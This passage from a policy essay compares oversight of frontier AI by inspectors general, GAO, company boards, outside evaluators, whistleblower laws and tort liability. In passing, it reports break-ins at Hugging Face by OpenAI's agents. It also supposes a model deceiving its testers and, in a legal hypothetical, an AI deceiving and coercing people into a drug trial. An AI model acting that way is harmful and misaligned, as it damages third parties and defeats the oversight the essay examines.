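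The inspectors general share a council that trains their staff and hosts many of their websites. The White House budget office also refused to release the council's funds for the financial year that began in October 2025. The site where most inspectors general publish their reports went offline, along with more than two dozen of their own websites and several portals for reporting fraud. Two senior Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Susan Collins, protested, and the budget office released some of the money in November. This was a common-mode failure, because dozens of watchdogs with separate budgets and bosses depended on one small organisation that a single office could close.

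By the end of 2025, 55% of the 38 inspector general posts that the president fills were vacant, according to CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*, as were 29 of all 72 inspector general posts. CREW is an advocacy group that opposes the dismissals, but in August 2026 the Congressional Research Service also described vacancies as persistently high. The next month, GAO found that temporary service in the Commerce Department's inspector general post had exceeded the legal time limit (*Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act*). CAISI, which tests frontier models, is part of that department.

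Some of the new appointees came from the administration they now audit. Chris Fox, who became inspector general for the intelligence agencies in October 2025, had been a senior adviser to the director of national intelligence. A former adviser may know where to look for problems, but will find it harder to convince people that he is impartial.

The average Cabinet department's inspector general's office also lost 19% of its staff between the end of 2024 and July 2026 (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*). The offices are publishing less too. Some of that drop may come from general staff cuts rather than fear, but there is also evidence of pressure. Trump replaced the acting inspector general at the Education Department, who had told Congress that officials there were obstructing an inquiry into staff cuts.

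The best evidence on the other side comes from the Pentagon. In December 2025, Storch's old office, under an acting head, published a report on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had sent details of planned air strikes over the messaging app Signal. It found that he had broken department rules by using his personal phone for official business. Hegseth had declined an interview, and the law doesn't let the inspector general subpoena federal employees to testify. The office could still identify a mistake by the head of the department and make it public, but it couldn't make anyone act, and Hegseth stayed in his job.

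### GAO's review of Pentagon AI

GAO is harder to intimidate because it belongs to Congress. Its head has a 15-year term, and the president can't dismiss them. According to Dorgelo and colleagues, the White House budget office has told agencies not to "feel compelled to cooperate at all with GAO". But the Pentagon cooperated with a long review of its AI.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 as report GAO-27-107837, examined whether the Pentagon was carrying out its "Responsible AI" policy, which is supposed to make its AI systems safe and trustworthy. In the summer of 2025, auditors surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, about one use of AI each. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses by February 2026 and thought the true number was higher. GAO warned that the ten cases couldn't represent the rest.

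EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports mixed answers. Nine of the ten respondents had set up oversight bodies or begun to. Seven said they would monitor their system's outputs continuously after deployment, but the other three didn't know whether anybody would. Four said they had not identified their system's operational risks, and four said that none of their system's requirements matched the principles of the department's policy.

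Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the central office had filled only three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts by February 2026. Officials thought it was unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished. The council that coordinates the work hadn't met between late 2024 and August 2025, and officials in four parts of the department said it could have helped with problems they ran into during that gap. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), one military service also said that the Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, which are the systems outsiders are least able to check.

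The office's place in the hierarchy makes this harder to fix. The office promotes the use of AI as well as overseeing it. In August 2025 the Pentagon transferred it from the deputy secretary to the official in charge of research and engineering. The move was meant to speed up the adoption of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

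The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's new recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the office's staffing needs. Its record on earlier recommendations may indicate how it will follow through. It has carried out six of the seven in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022). All six were for plans, procedures or definitions, which a department can write without changing how it uses AI. The seventh was to settle who is responsible for what when parts of the department collaborate on AI. The Pentagon agreed to it in 2022 and now expects to finish in April 2027. It has not completed any of the three recommendations on the AI workforce in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

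GAO is unusually good at the fifth stage of the loop, checking repairs, because it lists every recommendation publicly and keeps asking about it. But the Pentagon can agree to a recommendation and then do nothing for years, and only Congress can make it act sooner. The review also took about two years, so the survey answers were more than a year old when GAO published them, and AI models change a great deal in that time.

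### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Unlike an inspector general, a company board can dismiss the person in charge. This power was especially strong at OpenAI because the board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the business, and investors had no vote.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the public and the staff almost no detail. Within three days Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors left the board.

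Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, said in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the previous board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. The firm attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products.

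The staff reversed the board's decision within a week, faster than any court or regulator would have. If the directors were wrong, this can fairly be read as a quick correction. But the employees had never seen the board's evidence, and many stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion, so they would have had the same reason to rebel if the directors had been right. The threat to leave, which Hirschman calls exit, defeated the board's formal power because a company is not worth controlling if all its staff have moved to Microsoft. The directors might have done better if they had explained their decision, since they were asking employees to give up that money on trust.

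When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors. The foundation's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, which gives him some distance from commercial decisions. In November 2025 he declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped a release. Confidentiality may help directors speak frankly, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how carefully the committee reviews models.

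### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced a different design two months before OpenAI's crisis. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group with no financial stake in the company. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of Anthropic's directors, and that number is meant to grow to a majority of the board. They choose their own successors, so neither Anthropic's managers nor an individual investor can replace a trustee they disagree with.

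The trustees are better protected than the directors they choose and, in ordinary times, better protected than an inspector general. But Anthropic set up the trust so that a large enough majority of shareholders can change it and its powers without the trustees' consent. This guards against trustees who become foolish or corrupt, but it also means that united investors could remove the restraint when it most hurt their interests.

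Anthropic's trust is further from the work than OpenAI's old board was. Trustees choose directors, who supervise managers, who decide what to tell the directors about a model. The first two directors the trust chose, in 2024 and 2025, were the technology executives Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings. They know how to run a large company, but they would depend on others to explain whether a model was dangerous. The arrangement also doesn't protect the board from the threat that defeated OpenAI's directors, because most of Anthropic's researchers could likewise threaten to leave if they preferred a dismissed chief executive to the board.

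### Safety rules that the operator can rewrite

Both companies have published safety frameworks that set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will use if a model has them. A framework gives an internal watchdog specific commitments to enforce, but the company that wrote it can change it.

In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It argued that one company's pause would achieve little while others continued, and promised regular public reports on risk instead.

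Companies do need to revise these documents, because the early ones relied on guesses about models that nobody had built. The timing and direction of a change reveal more than the fact that a company made one. A company that loosens a rule just as it is about to delay a model appears never to have intended to obey it, whereas a change made well in advance may reflect better knowledge. Both of these changes were also responses to competitors, as the racing argument would predict.

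Under California's SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own safety framework. It can still weaken the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which makes such changes more visible.

Government operators also rewrite their rules. In its new AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon said that Responsible AI meant using models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military uses. Anthropic's two limits were constraints of this kind, so under the department's own safety policy its supplier's safeguards now counted as a fault. No inspector general or auditor had to approve the change.

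### Standing access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators could supply some of the independence that directors and internal safety teams lack, but today they mostly work by agreement with the developer. When METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the report. In return, METR had received confidential information about the model. The exchange may have been worthwhile, but readers couldn't know whether OpenAI had asked METR to remove anything.

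In 2026 developers offered evaluators more access. OpenAI let METR in to investigate break-ins by its agents, and Amodei's November plan would embed evaluators in every frontier company. Their value would depend partly on whether staff felt free to talk to them. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, reported being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR.

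An evaluator who is always present can notice things that a pre-release test would miss, such as a worrying result that a team decides not to repeat. But if evaluators are there by the company's invitation, it can send them home after a critical report, and they will think about that before they write one. No law would require the company to give Congress 30 days' notice, as the president must before removing an inspector general.

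The Nuclear Regulatory Commission offers a firmer model. It stations its own inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant in the United States, and the owner can't dismiss them or keep them out. It moves them to another site after at most seven years so they don't become too friendly with the staff. A similar arrangement for AI would protect evaluators from the developer, though not from a president who wanted them to be lenient or to harass a company he disliked.

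Protection from both would need a rule that no single person could remove them. American law already has such a rule for the Postal Service's inspector general, who can be dismissed only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty, and with the written agreement of at least seven of the nine postal governors and three members of a separate commission. The Pentagon's inspector general has much weaker protection. Extending the rule to AI inspectors in the executive branch would invite a legal challenge, because government lawyers argued in the inspectors general's case that limits on the president's power to remove them are unconstitutional. Evaluators at licensed private bodies might avoid that problem, provided that the developer couldn't choose which body to hire.

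## Whistleblowers and leaks from companies and from secret programmes

Even an evaluator whom nobody can dismiss often needs an employee to explain where to look. Engineers are the first to see failed tests and odd log entries, and some faults become known only because an engineer tells someone outside the team. Defenders of private development say this happens more easily at a company than in a secret programme, because employees who speak out risk their jobs and money but rarely prison. Supporters of state control can reply that officials have protected channels for reporting to Congress, and that the US government has never been good at keeping secrets.

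### Who exposes corporate fraud

The economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied how large frauds become public. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004. After removing foreign and smaller companies, dismissed cases and settlements below $3 million, they had 216 alleged frauds at American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They searched about 800 news articles per case for the person or organisation that first revealed the fraud.

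Employees uncovered 17% of cases, and journalists and industry regulators 13% each. The people whose job is to catch fraud did worse, with auditors finding 10%, the Securities and Exchange Commission (the American financial markets regulator) 7%, and shareholders 3%. When the economists weighted cases by fines and settlements, the journalists' share rose to 24%.

Of the employee whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said their employer had dismissed them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties because they spoke up. Financial rewards helped more than legal protection did. In healthcare, where whistleblowers who expose fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the protections Congress passed in 2002, after the Enron scandal,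 had any effect. AI laws that protect whistleblowers without rewarding them may therefore have little effect.

In a later article, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same economists estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients faced unusually close scrutiny from new auditors and others. The economists based their estimate on a comparison of the frauds that emerged at these companies with those at other firms.

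Companies are therefore far from transparent, even when misconduct is illegal and investors have money to lose. An AI safety mistake may be harder to expose, because it may break no law and cause no losses until a disaster.

In a 2010 survey of federal employees by the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears their appeals, about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report also described threats or reprisals. This rate isn't comparable with the 82%, which comes from people who exposed major scandals. More importantly, the survey doesn't estimate how many mistakes stay hidden. Repeating the fraud study for classified programmes would be difficult because they have no shareholders, whose lawsuits could give researchers a list of cases. There is therefore no detection rate for secret programmes to compare with the rough one for companies.

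### What the law allows people to disclose

The laws differ most in whom an employee may tell:

| | What they may report | Whom they may tell | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI company employee in California** | Suspected violations of law; safety staff may also report catastrophic risks | Managers or government authorities | Dismissal or a lawsuit for telling the press or a private group |
| **AI company worker in the EU** | Suspected breaches of EU rules | The employer, public authorities and, in some cases, the public | No protection for reporting a danger that EU rules don't cover |
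| **Most US federal employees** | Illegality, gross mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | Almost anyone, if the information isn't secret by law | Reprisals that are hard to prove |
| **US intelligence employee** | "Urgent concerns", such as serious abuses or false statements to Congress | Mainly inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees | Loss of security clearance, or prison for telling the press |

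California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who reports through it monthly updates, and report to their directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

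The protection has large gaps. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law excludes contractors, who often do safety testing, and that the state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation. A successful lawsuit could cost the company much more, but the dismissed employee would have to bring it.

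Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and every employee. San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) traces the narrowing to amendments in early September 2025. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower coverage, saying that companies feared for their trade secrets and that some employees might use the protection unfairly. Another late amendment excluded harm from the federal government's lawful activities. Even an engineer at a private company may therefore have no protection under this part of SB 53 for warning that a model is unsafe for a lawful military operation.

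Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger, with no threshold of 50 victims. Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists it as awaiting action in a Senate committee. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed in June 2026 to add nearly identical terms to the annual defence bill and extend them to contractors. According to the same article, the federal Whistleblower Protection Act already uses the "substantial and specific" standard, but only for government employees.

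European law protects more people. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) covers contractors, shareholders, directors and former staff, in both companies and public bodies. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) explains that the directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and that the AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. The directive's chapter on *Public Disclosures* even protects people who go straight to the public if they reasonably believe that a breach may cause irreversible damage. But they must be reporting a breach, and because the AI Act exempts research, a frightening internal test might not count as one. The directive also doesn't change national rules on classified information, so it would do little for staff at a secret military laboratory.

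### Secret channels and the Espionage Act

On paper, an ordinary American civil servant has better protection than an AI company employee, because the Whistleblower Protection Act often lets civil servants speak to the press about unclassified dangers. But federal employees who report wrongdoing as part of their normal duties can face a harder test for proving retaliation, and this could easily apply to a government employee whose job is testing AI models. A Senate statement on Capitol Releases describes a bill by Grassley and Senator Ron Wyden to remove this difference. California, by contrast, gives its broadest protection to people whose job is safety.

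The Whistleblower Protection Act excludes the main intelligence agencies. Congress created a separate route for their staff in 1998. An employee takes an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, the employee can still approach the committees, but must first tell the agency head and follow instructions for doing so securely. Later rules banned reprisals, though an employee who suffers one must generally rely on internal reviews and can't sue the agency.

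This route worked slowly in 2019. On 12 August an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The intelligence agencies' inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from the congressional intelligence committees. They received it after about six weeks, twice the time the law allows, and only after Atkinson had told them it existed. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

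Anyone who discloses secrets outside these channels risks prosecution under the Espionage Act of 1917, which punishes giving national defence information to people who aren't entitled to it with up to ten years in prison for each offence. Judges don't let defendants argue that the disclosure benefited the public. In 2018 Reality Winner, an intelligence contractor, received a sentence of five years and three months for sending a news website one classified report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems.

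Company employees, too, can go to prison for stealing trade secrets, but a 2016 federal law protects those who reveal a secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. That law doesn't cover telling a journalist. Even so, a prosecutor would normally have to show that the person took the secret for somebody's economic benefit, which is hard when an engineer gives a reporter evidence of a safety fault.

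The law does not seem to keep officials quiet. In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), the legal scholar David Pozen counted only about a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media since 1917, although officials leak constantly. He argued that presidents and their senior staff tolerate leaks because they find them useful for testing ideas, managing the press and showing the public some of what the government does. This explains why so much secret information reaches newspapers. But senior officials are less likely to tolerate leaks about mistakes, since they have the least reason to accept leaks that embarrass them.

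### The OpenAI dismissals

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, with nearly $2 million at stake. William Saunders, another former researcher, told senators that the agreement also required people to hide that they had signed it, according to San Francisco Public Press. This secrecy resembled a classification rule, except that nobody risked prison by breaking it. OpenAI gave way after journalists revealed the terms in May 2024.

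Two years later a dispute arose over current employees. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the two non-profits that OpenAI had invited to examine its records.

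NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives the researchers' accounts. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak said he got no details of what was wrong with his dealings with METR, and nothing in writing. Wang said the stated reason for her firing was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and hadn't been able to get the IT department to remove that access.

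Three safety researchers fired by OpenAI warned its safety leaders in a letter that the dismissals were discouraging their former colleagues from speaking freely. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety above the company's short-term interests (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and didn't dismiss people for raising concerns.

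The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Some of the information reportedly concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which any company would have good reason to protect. But OpenAI hasn't published its findings, and Korbak's job seems to have required talking to METR. Even if all three broke the rules, colleagues who don't know which conversations were forbidden will probably talk less to outsiders.

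California law would probably not have helped. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who said that the law protects employees who go to the government or to the right people within the company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. He thought the law probably shouldn't protect employees who do the latter, but did not judge whether OpenAI had acted properly.

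Bullock's view is reasonable, because otherwise almost anyone could call themselves a safety organisation and receive a company's secrets. But METR understands frontier models better than most state officials do. Legislators could resolve this by protecting disclosures to evaluators the government has licensed and bound to confidentiality. The independent evaluators in Amodei's plan would be obvious candidates.

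News of the dispute spread quickly despite the gaps in the law. Within about a week of the first reports, the researchers had published their letter and criticised OpenAI under their own names, and a member of Congress had said he would demand answers from the company. Three people dismissed from a classified laboratory could complain to an inspector general, but they would risk prosecution if they published the technical details.

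### The Reynolds crash report

On 6 October 1948, an American B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, while testing secret electronic equipment. Nine of the 13 men on board died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused to give it even to the judge, saying that disclosure would harm national security.

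In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court sided with the government by six votes to three. The justices recognised a privilege that lets the government withhold evidence if there is a reasonable danger that disclosing it would expose military secrets. They said a judge shouldn't automatically insist on reading the evidence first, and they didn't read the report themselves. The widows settled for less than the trial judge had awarded them.

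The daughter of one of the dead engineers found the declassified report online in 2000. It contained little about the secret equipment. Investigators had concluded that the aircraft was unsafe because the Air Force had not installed the heat shields that its own technical orders required to prevent engine fires. When the families tried to reopen the case, an appeals court ruled in 2005 that officials could have sincerely feared that details of the aircraft and its mission would help an enemy. They may have, but the claim of secrecy also kept evidence of negligence out of court for half a century.

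The Air Force knew within months what had gone wrong, despite the secrecy. But secrecy removed one of the main pressures to fix the mistake, and left outsiders unable to check whether other bombers had the shields.

The state secrets privilege can also block lawsuits against private companies. In 2010 an appeals court dismissed a lawsuit against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary that former prisoners accused of helping the CIA fly them to countries where they were tortured. The government wasn't a defendant, but it intervened, claiming that the case would expose state secrets. An AI company that does classified work could be protected in the same way.

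### The Snowden leak

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents showing that the agency was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. The records listed who called whom, when and for how long. The NSA had been collecting them since late 2001, and under secret court orders since 2006.

Overseers already knew about the programme. Judges on a secret court had repeatedly approved it, and members of the congressional intelligence committees had received briefings. Some senators objected, but secrecy rules stopped them from telling voters why. When the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told a Senate committee in March 2013 that the NSA did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans, senators who knew this was false couldn't publicly correct him.

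Correction came faster after the leak. In January 2014 an independent federal oversight board reported finding no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised collection on this scale. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act the next month, and the bulk collection ended in November. It had lasted about 14 years and ended less than two and a half years after Snowden made it public.

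This is strong evidence that secret oversight can fail when the overseers have the facts but no reason to act on them. The leak gave them a reason, because voters, companies and open courts could then respond. Snowden's critics say he should have used official channels. He says he raised concerns with colleagues and superiors, while the NSA says it found only one email from him, asking a legal question. As a contractor, he would have had weaker protection than a regular employee. The main official channels also led to inspectors general and congressional committees, and the committees had already accepted the programme.

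The leak also did harm. A House committee said in 2016 that Snowden had taken about 1.5 million documents, most of them unrelated to Americans' privacy and some concerning military secrets. His supporters dispute this account. But a person who exposes an unlawful programme can also endanger legitimate ones, especially by taking far more documents than they need.

### When a leak spreads dangerous knowledge

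Some secrets are worth keeping even when secrecy has serious drawbacks. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch company, took them to Pakistan and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Neither the secret state project nor the private company stopped its insider, and nobody could take the knowledge back. A stolen frontier model could spread in the same way.

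The usual defence is to let fewer people see each secret, but this also reduces the number who could report a mistake. Suppose each person with access has a 2% chance of reporting a serious fault outside the project and a 0.1% chance of stealing the model (both invented figures). If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is:

| People with access | Someone reports the fault | Someone steals the model |
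|---|---|---|
| **200** | 98% | 18% |
| **20** | 33% | 2% |

The smaller team is much safer from theft, but its members will probably not report the fault. Fear of dismissal also reduces reporting more in the smaller team. If a much-discussed dismissal halves everyone's willingness to report, the chance of a report falls from 98% to 87% in the large team and from 33% to 18% in the small one. Real colleagues influence each other, so one dismissal could silence many people at once, and one resignation could encourage others to speak up.

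The trade-off is less severe when a project can secure the model without restricting reports of its faults. A developer can stop employees from copying a model's parameters and still let them tell an inspector that the model deceived its testers. An employee can describe most faults in a few pages, without details that would help anyone build or steal the model.

A few faults are harder to report safely because the evidence is itself dangerous, such as a workable recipe for a pathogen that a model has produced. Publishing the recipe would be a mistake whoever owns the model, and so would leaving it with the managers who want to release the model. The employee needs an expert outside the project who can read the evidence, keep it secret and order the developer to stop. In the United States, neither SB 53 nor the intelligence channel provides one. An intelligence inspector general can't halt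 the work. California's attorney general can receive the report but, the Institute for Law & AI notes, has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law.

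## Who pays for harm: company liability and state immunity

Managers can more easily ignore an engineer's warning if others will pay for the harm. Tort law, which covers accidents and other civil wrongs, lets victims claim compensation from whoever injured them. A developer that expects to lose such a case and can afford to pay has a reason to fix a dangerous model before it hurts anyone. But no developer could pay for the worst catastrophes, and courts often can't make a state pay even for smaller ones.

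### Negligence and strict liability

American courts mostly apply the negligence rule, under which a company pays for harm only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. Courts apply strict liability mainly to unusually dangerous activities. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

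The legal economist Steven Shavell worked out how the two rules affect behaviour. In *Liability for Accidents* (2005), he supposes that a company spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society does best when the total expected cost, x + p(x)h, is as low as possible. For a model that might cause $100 million of harm, the invented figures could be:

| Spending on tests | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total expected cost |
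|---|---|---|---|
| **$0** | 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
| **$2 million** | 3% | $3 million | $5 million |
| **$6 million** | 1% | $1 million | $7 million |

Spending $2 million on tests is best. A company under strict liability will spend that amount because it bears the total cost. A company under negligence will do the same if courts treat $2 million of tests as reasonable care, since it then owes no damages.

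The rules give the company different incentives to release the model. Suppose the model is worth only $4 million, all of it profit to the company. That is less than the $5 million total cost, so the company should not release it. Under strict liability, the company would expect to lose $1 million and would hold the model back. Under negligence, it would release the model, because it would spend $2 million on tests, keep the other $2 million and leave victims to bear the remaining risk.

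Negligence is also harder to prove. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil points out that a victim must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that courts don't count refraining from building the model as one. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), however, argues that voluntary AI standards already carry weight in American negligence cases. For example, if a developer skipped a test that its own safety framework required, a victim could point to that test as a reasonable precaution.

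Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale defends negligence liability in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), partly because it takes more account of the benefits that risky work brings to other people. If a model did something that would be a serious wrong or crime if a person did it, he would let a jury hear the case without further evidence of the developer's carelessness. For example, someone whose computer was broken into by an AI agent wouldn't need to find the engineer's mistake.

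### When lawsuits work better than regulation

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compared lawsuits with rules that apply before any harm occurs. In his view, which works better depends on who knows more about the risk, what each system costs to run, whether the company could pay for the harm, and whether anyone would sue it.

Lawsuits have two advantages over regulation for frontier AI. Developers understand their models better than officials do, and lawsuits cost less to administer because courts need to act only after an injury. Regulation is better where the harm could exceed a company's assets or victims can't tell who caused it. For example, people who catch an engineered disease may never learn that a model helped to design it. Shavell's later paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that either tool could be the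 better choice if only one is used, but using both is generally best.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and its models have a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. Society's expected loss is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion a year. The developer can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion a year.

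Now suppose a safeguard costing $0.4 billion a year would halve the risk. It would save society $5 billion a year, but under strict liability it would save the developer only $0.25 billion, so the developer would not buy it. A negligence rule works better here, as Shavell showed. If a court would consider the safeguard part of reasonable care, a developer that buys it escapes liability and saves the full $0.5 billion. But if the safeguard cost $1 billion, the developer would not buy it under either rule.

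A higher share price would help less than it seems, because a disaster on this scale would probably destroy much of the company's value. Shavell lists other remedies. A government could tax the developer on the expected harm, here $10 billion a year, whether or not an accident happened. Courts could also hold a richer party liable if it has some control over the developer, as a large investor might. Managers who would risk their shareholders' money might be more careful if they could go to prison.

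### Weil's punitive damages

Weil would make developers pay punitive damages for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he imagines an AI system that deceives and coerces people into joining a drug trial. The trial injures 100 of them, causing $100,000 of harm to each and $10 million in total. A jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

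His formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, sets each victim's punitive award at:

expected catastrophic harm × victim's share of all ordinary damages × relative link to the catastrophic risk.

The link measures how much precautions against this type of injury would also reduce the chance of catastrophe, compared with precautions against other injuries the model causes. A company therefore couldn't save much money by preventing minor accidents in ways that left the catastrophic risk unchanged.

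The $50 billion developer's expected loss is $9.5 billion a year less than society's. If provable smaller accidents happened about once a year, courts could close the gap by charging the developer $9.5 billion for each. If they happened once in ten years, each charge would have to be $95 billion, but the developer could pay at most $50 billion. Its expected loss would be about $5.5 billion a year, which is 11 times its loss without the scheme but only a little over half of society's. Weil accepts that his proposal works poorly if developers expect few such accidents.

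American law is a serious obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Weil wants legislators to change that rule, but they could not so easily change the constitutional limit on the size of awards. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned an award of $145 million to a couple who had received $1 million for their actual losses. It said few awards of ten or more times the actual losses would be constitutional. The ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1. The Court also objected to punishing a company for other people's hypothetical claims, which is close to what Weil proposes. A fine that legislators set in advance might survive more easily, because the Court was worried about arbitrary awards and lack of fair notice.

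Another difficulty is that nobody can yet measure risks like the 0.2% precisely, and a jury that chose 0.02% instead would cut the punitive damages from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators must make the same estimate, at least implicitly, before an accident has given them any evidence. This is a good answer to people who prefer regulation, but it doesn't make the jury's estimate more reliable.

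Ramakrishnan's objection matters most for correcting mistakes. He expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, since a future victim could use a worrying test result in court. Weil would base damages on what the developer knew "or reasonably should have" known, so refusing to test wouldn't be a complete defence. But a jury would struggle to work out what the missing tests would have found. Ramakrishnan concludes that officials or neutral experts must make sure developers look for risks, whatever the courts do afterwards.

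### Compulsory insurance and the Price-Anderson Act

Weil would also make developers buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer couldn't release a model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up the money instead. According to Shavell, compulsory insurance works well only if insurers can see how careful their customers are, because otherwise a company with full cover has less reason to take care.

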